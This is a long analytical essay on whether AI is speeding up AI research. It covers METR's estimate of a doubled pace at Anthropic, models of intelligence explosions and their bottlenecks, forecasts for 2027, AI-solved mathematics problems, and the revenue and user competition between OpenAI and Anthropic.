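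| Overall speed-up | How much faster better methods must arrive | Labour uplift at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 times | 2.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 times | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 7 |
| 3 | 4.4 times | 19 |

The uplift rises steeply because training compute contributes a fixed amount of progress, so any increase has to come from better methods, and the uplift is the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra rounds the methods speedup needed to double the overall pace to between 2 and 3 times, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9. If AI causes only 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, the middle of the range falls from 7 to about 5.5.

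An uplift of this size can start the faster pace but can't maintain it as the easier discoveries run out. Suppose research used to need 50 percent more labour each year to keep up the old pace, and hiring supplied it. If better methods arrive 2.7 times as fast, the labour needed multiplies by 1.5 to the power of 2.7, or about three, each year. Hiring still supplies only the 50 percent, so the uplift has to double every year. Starting at 7, it reaches 10, Cotra's rough estimate for today, after six months. The 50 percent figure is invented. If growth in experiment compute also helped to sustain the old pace, labour would have to grow even faster.

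An uplift of 10 means more than most people would imagine. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. That would help more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people have to coordinate and rarely get ten times as much done. Redwood Research similarly describes a fourfold uplift as help that a company would value as much as having its technical staff do four hours of everything, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. In April, the Redwood author thought that even a fourfold uplift was very unlikely.

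The figure of 12 from Anthropic's staff seems to support Cotra, but it comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also judge their own speed badly. In a METR trial in the first half of 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20 percent slower, and Todd notes that such programmers greatly overestimate the help they get.

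That trial is too old to be much evidence about today's models, and its successor failed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that many programmers refused to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. The programmers who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the gain. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also could not reliably say how long each task took.

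How much a labour uplift speeds up progress is as uncertain as the uplift itself. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff then reported. The same formula gives that result only if labour counts for about a quarter of research output and experiment compute for three quarters. With those weights, an uplift of 12 speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6, compared with about 2.5 under Cotra's equal weights, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. METR's estimate of 2 falls between these figures, so it doesn't show which weights are right.

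Tom Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks the doubling at least rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from helping. That inference is fair if AI caused most of the doubling. But if nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning made progress easier to find, the doubling shows much less about labour.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that Anthropic's researchers now do in a month what used to take them a year, while the company's models improve in six months as much as they used to in a year. In those six months, the researchers do work that would once have taken them six years. Much of the extra effort goes into experiments that have to wait for chips, and into discoveries that are harder than earlier ones.

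This gap could help people who build protective tools. Suppose a security tool needs four months of engineering and hardly any compute for experiments. With a tenfold uplift, a team finishes it in 12 days, during which AI advances as much as it would have in 24 days at the old pace. Before the uplift, AI would have advanced by four months while the team built the tool. So work that is mostly labour may now be easier to finish in time. But the team needs models as good as the ones Anthropic's staff use, some of which nobody outside the company can buy, and the tool's users may still take months to adopt it.

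### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks give a badly misleading picture of how fast AI is improving. He compares the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research.

His comparison uses the horizon at 80 percent success. For the same models, the horizon that forecasters would infer from the Epoch index is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal measurement and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, are over 110 times as long as either company's figure. For the best model from any developer on September 1, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, so forecasters would have expected it to handle tasks that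 take a person more than three working days. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which work out at about 12 and 9 minutes.

Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so it leaves out vague instructions, missing information and goals that change halfway through. Real research is full of these, even in computer science. He thinks the forecasters should now change their minds, but he does not accuse them of carelessness, since they had no data from inside the companies when they made their models.

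He also says the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than *AI 2027* or the benchmark trend would predict. For the pace of progress, this widening matters more than the gap itself. If benchmarks always overstated real ability 33 times, they would still measure its growth correctly, and at tenfold growth a year, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half. If the gap keeps widening, ability on real work is growing more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, and a speed-up factor based on them exaggerates how much a few weeks matter. However, his evidence of widening so far covers only four or five months.

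One of three objections Naam lists from his critics is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert into task lengths. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, since METR did not test the model at that length. Because horizons grow exponentially while the index rises in roughly a straight line, a small error in index points becomes a large error in hours. That could shrink the gap considerably, but only a very large error would turn 6 hours into 12 minutes.

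Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can explain part of the 133-fold gap, because the extrapolation follows the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares benchmark and internal results for the same models. It does limit what we can conclude about METR's finding from Naam's evidence, because Naam has almost no data from Anthropic, the company METR measured.

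The third objection, which may be the strongest, is that some tasks are impossible. Some requests inside a company fail because a file is missing, the idea was wrong or the person asking didn't know what they wanted, and no expert could have completed them either. If 15 percent of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent are impossible at every task length, even a perfect model has no 80 percent horizon. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, so a model's horizons on benchmarks and on company requests may differ a great deal even when it is equally good at both kinds of work.

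Even so, Naam's figures are hard to reconcile with a tenfold labour uplift. If people keep doing the same work, AI has to do the tasks that fill 90 percent of their time to make them ten times as fast. Todd made a similar calculation in the spring about Opus 4.6, which had an 80 percent time horizon of one hour on METR's tasks. He guessed that it could automate less than half of researchers' work, giving a less than twofold uplift, unless they switched to projects that could use huge amounts of basic engineering.

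Researchers at Anthropic seem to have switched to some extent, since they now try ideas they would once have skipped. An idea that nobody thought worth a day of work is probably worth less than the ones they were already testing, so ten times as many experiments would bring less than ten times the progress. Internal horizon measurements from Anthropic would help show whether its models take over most of a researcher's day or mainly add experiments that take little effort. Naam calls it irresponsible that a company about to announce a doubled pace has not published them.

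## Could a year of progress fit into weeks?

If Anthropic has doubled its pace, it now makes as much progress in six months as it would have made in a year at its old pace. Fitting that year into five weeks would take a tenfold speedup, and a single gain in researchers' productivity is unlikely to be large enough. Forecasters who expect a speedup of tenfold or more mostly rely on feedback, in which better AI does more AI research and so produces still better AI.

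Feedback of this kind is common and usually weak. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including the Xerox employees designing the next photocopier, but the effect on photocopier design faded almost at once. AI could be different because it may take over most of the work of building its successor.

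Chan and colleagues estimate how much research labour AI systems would add if they matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a researcher's day of work takes between 50,000 and 5 million. Its chips could therefore do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands.

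### Three loops and how strong they are

The three feedback loops that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe for Forethought differ in strength as well as speed. The table gives their rough odds that each loop alone would make progress accelerate once AI does all the work in it, and their estimate of how far each could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
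|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | about 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| AI improves chip technology | many months to refit factories and make new chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| AI and robots build more chip factories | years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The software and chip technology loops together have a 75 percent chance of accelerating, and all three loops together have a 90 percent chance. These odds don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles.

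The software loop is therefore the least likely to sustain itself, and forecasts of a year's progress in weeks depend on it. The loop through chip factories is the most reliable because robots that can build every machine they need can double their output by doubling their numbers, even if the robots don't improve. Any improvement would raise output further.

Even a strong software loop would eventually end. At the earlier rate of threefold a year, better training methods would take about 25 years to produce a trillionfold gain. At ten times that rate, they would take two and a half years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also find it plausible that software progress would slow after a thousandfold gain, and that later growth would depend on chips. A thousandfold gain takes seven or eight months at ten times the old rate, so the period in which weeks matter so much might be over within a year.

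### When better AI outruns harder ideas

Better AI supplies more research labour, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Whether software progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger. Chan and colleagues put this in an equation:

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

A is the quality of AI software and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra research labour speeds up discovery, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The equation assumes that AI does all the research, that doubling A doubles the effective number of researchers, and that neither computing power nor data runs short. Growth then speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which economists write as a condition on the returns to research effort:

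r = λ ÷ β > 1

If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the quality of the software, so the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

The tenfold speed-up within a year and a half comes from this equation. Averaging estimates for three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 months and the ninth about 16 days. Nine doublings take 17 months, and by then the pace has risen more than tenfold.

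Most of that rise comes late. After 14 months the pace is only about four times today's, and it passes ten times about three months later. A government that waited for a fourfold speed-up to start preparing would have about three months before the pace reached ten times today's.

The result is sensitive to r. The table shows the same calculation for other values of r, with β held at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

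| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until software progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | never |
| 1.0 | the same | never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 31 months |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 9 months |

The central estimates for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend well below 1, one of them to 0.38. The estimates might also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have needed the extra chips. Most of them also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which might make them too low. And economists have tested equations like this one against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than doubling every 16 days.

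The tenfold figure also covers software only. If software progress became ten times as fast while training compute kept growing at the rate used in earlier sections, overall progress would be about 6.3 times as fast, and a year's worth of progress would take a little over eight weeks instead of five.

### Why cheaper AI may matter more than smarter AI

The equation treats an AI system that is twice as good as if it were two AI systems. The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for research, because it means that enough first-year computer science students could replace one of the field's best researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he therefore splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

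In this model, an explosion happens only if AI both becomes more efficient and learns new tasks fast enough. If AI gets much more efficient but cannot learn new tasks, it can write code with very little compute, but it still has to wait for people to decide which experiments are worth running. If it learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work, so the company has no more automated labour than before.

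Tadepalli measures efficiency and capability by their returns, the number of times each doubles when total research effort doubles, and both returns have to exceed 1. AI has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research labour grew about 2.4-fold, and he takes the ratio of the logarithms to get returns of 1.07 for efficiency. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. After he removes the part of the trend that came from more training compute, the returns are 3.45.

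So capability meets its condition easily, and efficiency barely does. All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, and only the efficiency condition failed in another 37 percent. He warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and too old.

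Efficiency is also the largest source of doubt. One of the estimates he uses puts its growth at about 9 percent a year, and another at more than threefold. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did. Learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs combined. AI companies could probably settle much of this with their existing records of what it costs to run models of a given quality.

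The 49 percent and Forethought's 50 percent draw on overlapping research about the returns to software work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it is. But his model makes an explosion look harder in other ways, because AI never takes over the last human tasks, and if AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would count only as a gain in efficiency.

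An explosion in this sense also doesn't have to be quick. In Chan and colleagues' equation, with returns of 1.07, progress takes about seven years to become ten times as fast.

### How short a round of improvement can get

Taken literally, both models imply that AI reaches infinite quality by some date if returns stay above 1, which nobody expects. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains what is likely to happen instead.

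Ord points out that AI improves in rounds. Someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one, and he calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many can happen by any given date, so AI's quality stays finite however much each round adds. He thinks such a minimum is very likely. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up while AI shortens the rounds, settle at a fast but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches some limit.

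This makes a tenfold pace harder to reach, but does not rule it out. At that pace, software quality would double about every two weeks, while training a leading model now takes three months or more. If training still took three months, each new model would have to improve a hundredfold on the last. Developers could avoid such leaps by repeatedly improving a finished model, or by using better methods to train new models faster. Ord doubts that the fastest improvement loops, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffolding, would achieve much while the underlying model stays the same.

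Ord and Tadepalli also disagree about what measurements can show. Tadepalli calculates returns from a few years of data and assumes that they stay constant. Ord argues that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether an explosion will continue, because weak returns can become strong later, or the reverse. He wants AI companies to report their generation times.

Whether growth is infinite or just fast matters little for the timing of decisions. As Ord says, a steady tenfold speed-up would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it would still bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

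### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast sharply after METR reported on Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

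Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had moved their dates only slightly in the earlier forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their favourite method was to measure how much faster AI made programmers, estimate how quickly the extra speed was doubling, and extend the trend to the point where a company would rather lose its human software engineers than AI's help with coding.

The November update mostly concerns a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

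They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI handles | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
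| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Their own model, keeping only the runs with a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall within a year of each other, but the methods are far from independent. Nearly all start from data about Anthropic, and the forecasters name METR's report as their biggest influence. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which reaches superintelligence within a year, starts from the same report. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, at 1.3, much of the case for 2027 disappears.

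A further problem is that the last method in the table keeps only the few runs in which the earlier model matched METR's figure. That is sensible if the model had the right structure and the wrong numbers, but the group investigated why its model had failed and reached no firm conclusion. Because the model gave METR's figure such a low probability, there is also some reason to think the measurement is too high.

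A superhuman AI researcher would not guarantee that a company could make a year of progress in five weeks. The company would still have the same chips for experiments, and its returns to research might be below 1.

### A century in a decade without a software loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse also reach a tenfold speed-up, using a different method. Their calculation covers technology in general, and it holds even if AI never causes explosive progress in its own software.

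They first estimate how much research it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. They use an equation much like the one above, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, values that economists have fitted to the whole economy. Because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, making progress ten times as fast immediately would take about 21.5 times the research effort. Effort would then have to keep growing to maintain that pace, since ideas would also run out ten times as quickly. The number of researchers has grown about 4 percent a year, so effort would now have to grow 40 percent a year, or 29-fold over ten years. Together, the two increases would multiply research effort by about 620 over the decade, which means roughly doubling it every year.

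They then estimate how much research effort AI could supply. At the rates they reported in 2025, AI models became about ten times as efficient to run each year, and the supply of chips for running them grew 2.5-fold, so the amount of work AI could do grew about 25-fold a year. For a conservative case, they assume that training runs stop growing, that no software loop takes off, and that the other trends slow down. In that case, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year once it equals all human research effort. Over a decade it grows ten-millionfold, which is enough for more than 300 years of progress under the equation.

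The gap between 620 and ten million leaves a lot of room for error. But the equation assumes that thinking can replace everything else in research, and some experiments have to happen one after another. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation in which extra researchers become useless much sooner. With that equation, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is then no longer clear.

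They still expect a century of progress in a decade, partly because large advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a standstill in a field like particle physics. Where experiments are scarce, AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the best ones and analysing the results. It could also reuse old data, run simulations and eventually operate robots.

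This is a good reply if the question is how much technology the world will have in total. It is less useful to someone waiting for a particular medicine, because they gain nothing from a century of progress in mathematics.

### What could hold the pace down

The most serious obstacle to a software explosion is probably the shortage of computing power for experiments. Suppose AI gives a company a thousand times as much research labour but no more computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments count equally, as in Cotra's formula, better methods arrive 32 times as fast. If labour counts for only a quarter, they arrive 5.6 times as fast, which makes overall progress less than four times as fast. If no idea is worth anything until someone tests it at full scale, the extra labour can only help the company pick better ideas to test.

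Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. More efficient methods do not remove this limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion.

Experiments may have to get larger as AI advances. Research that Tadepalli cites accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model. A laboratory that tested those changes only on small models might have concluded that most of them were barely worthwhile. But researchers already use series of small models to predict how large ones will behave, and a huge automated workforce might get much better at this.

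Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues say that after 2028 the supply of internet text is on course to be too small to sustain even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics, programming and AI research, where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt worked, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and how much this matters depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. The table uses Tadepalli's formula to show the largest possible increase in research output if AI did its share of the tasks instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed.

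| Share of tasks that AI does | No task can make up for another | Tadepalli's central assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 60 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |

A tenfold rise requires AI to do 90 percent of the work on the strict assumption, but only about 60 percent on Tadepalli's. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. On the strict assumption, that share alone can't explain a doubled pace, so much of the current gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent. But if the share keeps growing at a similar rate, this obstacle could shrink within a year or two.

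Mowshowitz thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic has not yet hit a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. This mildly supports forecasts of explosive AI progress, but a company moving at twice its old pace may not have got far enough to hit such limits.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that what mainly limits the pace of change lies outside the laboratory. In their view, a new method changes the world only after people have built products on it, organisations have adopted them and workers have changed how they do their jobs. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is even slower, with good reason, in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

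An AI company can use its own models the day they finish training, even if other organisations adopt them slowly. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals and power grids will adopt AI slowly, and AI research could still speed up tenfold. Their argument is a stronger objection to the idea that a century of progress could fit into a decade, because much of that progress would consist of things that people have to build, approve and learn to use. Slow adoption might also slow AI research indirectly, if it leaves companies without enough revenue to pay for the next data centre.

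The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is speeding up engineering inside AI labs but doubts that this leads to general superintelligence. On this view, a company could test ideas and write software far faster than in 2024 and still end up with models that are extremely good at engineering but unreliable at other tasks.

Ord's analysis partly supports this view. Most models of an explosion measure how efficiently AI does research, so they predict an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at work where nobody can easily score the result. METR's time horizons have a similar limit. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of task METR tests, but a system could have that and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

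A weakness of Lambert's position is that choosing research directions may be another skill companies can train AI to do. They have years of records of which ideas worked, and a strong incentive to use them.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics shows what AI can do in a field where most of these obstacles are missing. It needs no laboratory or regulator's approval, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. MacAskill and Moorhouse named it in 2025 as one of the fields that AI would speed up most.

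In late November 2026, AI companies released solutions to several famous problems within two days. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The next day OpenAI released a proof that settles how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size, described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). It also released solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

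Specialists had worked on these problems for decades, so the results count against the idea that hard problems will stay out of AI's reach because people have already found everything easy. The results also make it hard to argue that AI can only do routine engineering, at least for problems with a precise statement and a proof that someone can check.

These results do not give a speed-up factor. Solving a 45-year-old problem in November does not amount to 45 years of mathematical progress, and nobody has a good unit for measuring such progress. Companies also choose which results to announce and when, so two days of announcements may reflect months of work. Progress was uneven within mathematics too. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that, over roughly the same months, AI-assisted searches used a technique from 2006 to raise the record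 for one measure of an elliptic curve from 29 to 32.

AI research resembles mathematics in some ways. The work is digital, success is often easy to score, and a new training method can be used at once. But mathematicians don't need to test their ideas on huge clusters of chips, so the proofs provide almost no evidence about the shortage of compute for experiments. For example, training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices, but the matrix theorem concerns how the work grows as matrices become arbitrarily large. It doesn't show whether the new method is any faster at the sizes chips handle now.

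Medicine is further from fitting a year of progress into weeks. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six years to test and approve. If AI cut discovery to four weeks but testing and approval still took six years, the drug would reach patients in a little over six years instead of ten. The whole process would be only about 1.6 times as fast, even though discovery would be 52 times as fast.

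## Do early product leads last?

If a year of AI progress ever fits into weeks, a company one month ahead of its rivals will launch a far better product. How much that is worth depends partly on whether the company keeps any advantage once its rivals catch up. Research on first movers suggests that new technology tends to erode early leads, but it mostly covers slower industries, such as mobile telephony. AI companies have been competing for the public's attention since late 2022, and their short record is a closer comparison.

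### ChatGPT and the assistant Anthropic held back

Anthropic could probably have released a product like ChatGPT before OpenAI did in November 2022. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the company, then a startup of about 50 people, finished training the first Claude that summer. Amodei feared that releasing it would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept it inside the company for more safety testing. ChatGPT came out about three months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV.

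Amodei has told this story more than once, most recently in a 2026 podcast that NDTV covered, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Neither account includes a side-by-side test of Claude and ChatGPT, or evidence that 50 people could have kept a service running for millions of users. It is fairly certain that Anthropic withheld a capable chatbot, but much less certain that Claude would have been as successful as ChatGPT.

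By waiting, Anthropic went from about three months ahead of ChatGPT to three or four months behind. Perrigo thinks waiting probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei says that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" and that the world gained "a few months" before the race began.

OpenAI still has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Its biggest challenger by audience is Google, whose Gemini app has passed 1 billion users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

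| | OpenAI, weekly users | Google's Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | 900 million (late February) | over 750 million (fourth quarter) |
| July 2026 | nearly 1 billion | 950 million |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion (September) | over 1 billion (October) |

The table understates OpenAI's lead because it counts OpenAI's users weekly and Gemini's monthly, and fewer people use Gemini in a given week than in a month. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user every month, but as a weekly user in only about one week out of four. If half of Gemini's monthly users used it in any given week, its weekly audience would be a little over 500 million, and OpenAI's would be more than twice as large. The true share is not public.

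Both audiences grew by about a third over the period in the table, so these figures don't suggest that Google is catching up worldwide. But OpenAI grew more slowly than it had hoped. In late July, The Information reported that ChatGPT was only then approaching a billion weekly users, seven months after the company's target date. CTV News also mentions stronger competition. OpenAI described the 1.2 billion as a "collective" figure, which may include people who use its other products.

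Measures of how much people use each assistant look worse for OpenAI. Rijo cites the audience-measurement company Comscore, which found that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants fell from 70 to 50 percent between January and June 2026. Gemini's share rose from 17 to 30 percent, so ChatGPT went from about four times Gemini's volume to less than twice. ChatGPT received more prompts in June than in January only if the total across all seven assistants grew by more than 40 percent. Comscore did not disclose how many people it tracked or its margin of error. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI claimed six times as many web visits and mobile sessions as the next AI app, but these measure a different activity from prompts.

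### Why ChatGPT stayed ahead

An early launch is only one possible explanation for ChatGPT's lead. OpenAI was older and larger than Anthropic, and ChatGPT set off a rush of investment that helped pay for better models. If ChatGPT had been the best assistant throughout, people would have had good reason to choose it even if it had launched later.

ChatGPT kept its huge audience even when rival products were arguably better. By some measures, Perrigo reports, Claude 3 was the most capable public model when Anthropic released it in March 2024. In December 2025 a new version of Gemini topped the leaderboards, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one*. The fact that people stayed with ChatGPT both times is better evidence for the power of habit and a familiar name than its launch date is.

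OpenAI also changed the model behind ChatGPT without asking users to open a new account or learn a new program, so its lead in users never depended on one model. Railways similarly kept their gauge while replacing all their trains.

A fast start was not enough to secure a lasting lead, even for OpenAI. Its video app Sora reached first place in Apple's App Store after launching in September 2025, but usage then stopped growing. Its agent mode, which operated a web browser for the user, reportedly lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for. Both products had OpenAI's name and publicity behind them. ChatGPT's early users, by contrast, evidently kept finding uses for it.

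### Coding, where the first company fell behind

Choosing the right product early might explain Anthropic's rise. It concentrated on coding and business customers, while OpenAI tried many things at once. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had much more revenue than OpenAI.

However, OpenAI was in that market first. According to Tech Brew, its first commercial product, released in 2020, was an interface that let developers and businesses use its models, and it launched its first coding tool, Codex, in 2021. Anthropic was only founded that year. Amodei told Fortune that when the company began, "we didn’t have any idea about how we would make money". Anthropic may also have focused on business partly because it held Claude back, and OpenAI already had the consumers by the time Claude was released.

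ChatGPT's success drew OpenAI's attention away from its older business. During 2025, OpenAI launched or announced Sora, a web browser called Atlas, shopping features and a hardware device designed with Jony Ive. Altman compared this to "betting on a series of startups", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. Current and former employees said the company moved chips between teams at short notice and had a strategy that was hard to follow. Meanwhile, Anthropic stayed out of audio, image and video generation.

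OpenAI changed course twice. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red", an internal alarm meant to make staff concentrate on ChatGPT, not coding. He said the company would delay other projects, including advertising (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*). Google was the main threat then, though many software engineers already preferred Anthropic. Tech Brew notes that product launches seem to have continued at much the same rate.

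The second change came in March 2026, when Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." She called Anthropic's success a wake-up call. OpenAI would now concentrate on coding tools and business customers, and it planned to move video generation into ChatGPT.

### The revenue figures

The table compares the two companies' quarterly revenue. Anthropic's figures come from its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's latest figure comes from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's earlier figures are calculated from the growth rates in the same report, so they are approximate.

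| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |

OpenAI's revenue went from 2.5 times Anthropic's to less than 60% of it in a year. Anthropic's revenue grew from only $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*.

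The comparison probably overstates Anthropic's lead somewhat. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). For sales through cloud marketplaces, Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, including any part the cloud company keeps (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). If OpenAI counts only its own share of similar sales, the two totals are not directly comparable. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have to fall by 41 percent to match OpenAI's, which seems too much for an accounting difference to explain.

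Leaked figures can also be badly wrong. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, when earlier reports had implied about $70 billion.

Market-share data are even weaker evidence. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, found in March 2026 that Anthropic was rapidly taking business customers from OpenAI. OpenAI objected that Ramp's sample was too small, and the technology analyst Evans (2026) says he has also questioned the sample. The revenue figures do at least confirm the direction of the change.

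### Whether OpenAI's change of course worked

OpenAI's coding business grew after March. Quartz reported that Codex had more than two million weekly users that month, about four times as many as in January. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that Codex and a related product, ChatGPT Work, together had over 35 million by the end of September. Because the later figure includes ChatGPT Work, the seventeenfold increase overstates the growth of Codex alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's entire enterprise business doubled in the third quarter.

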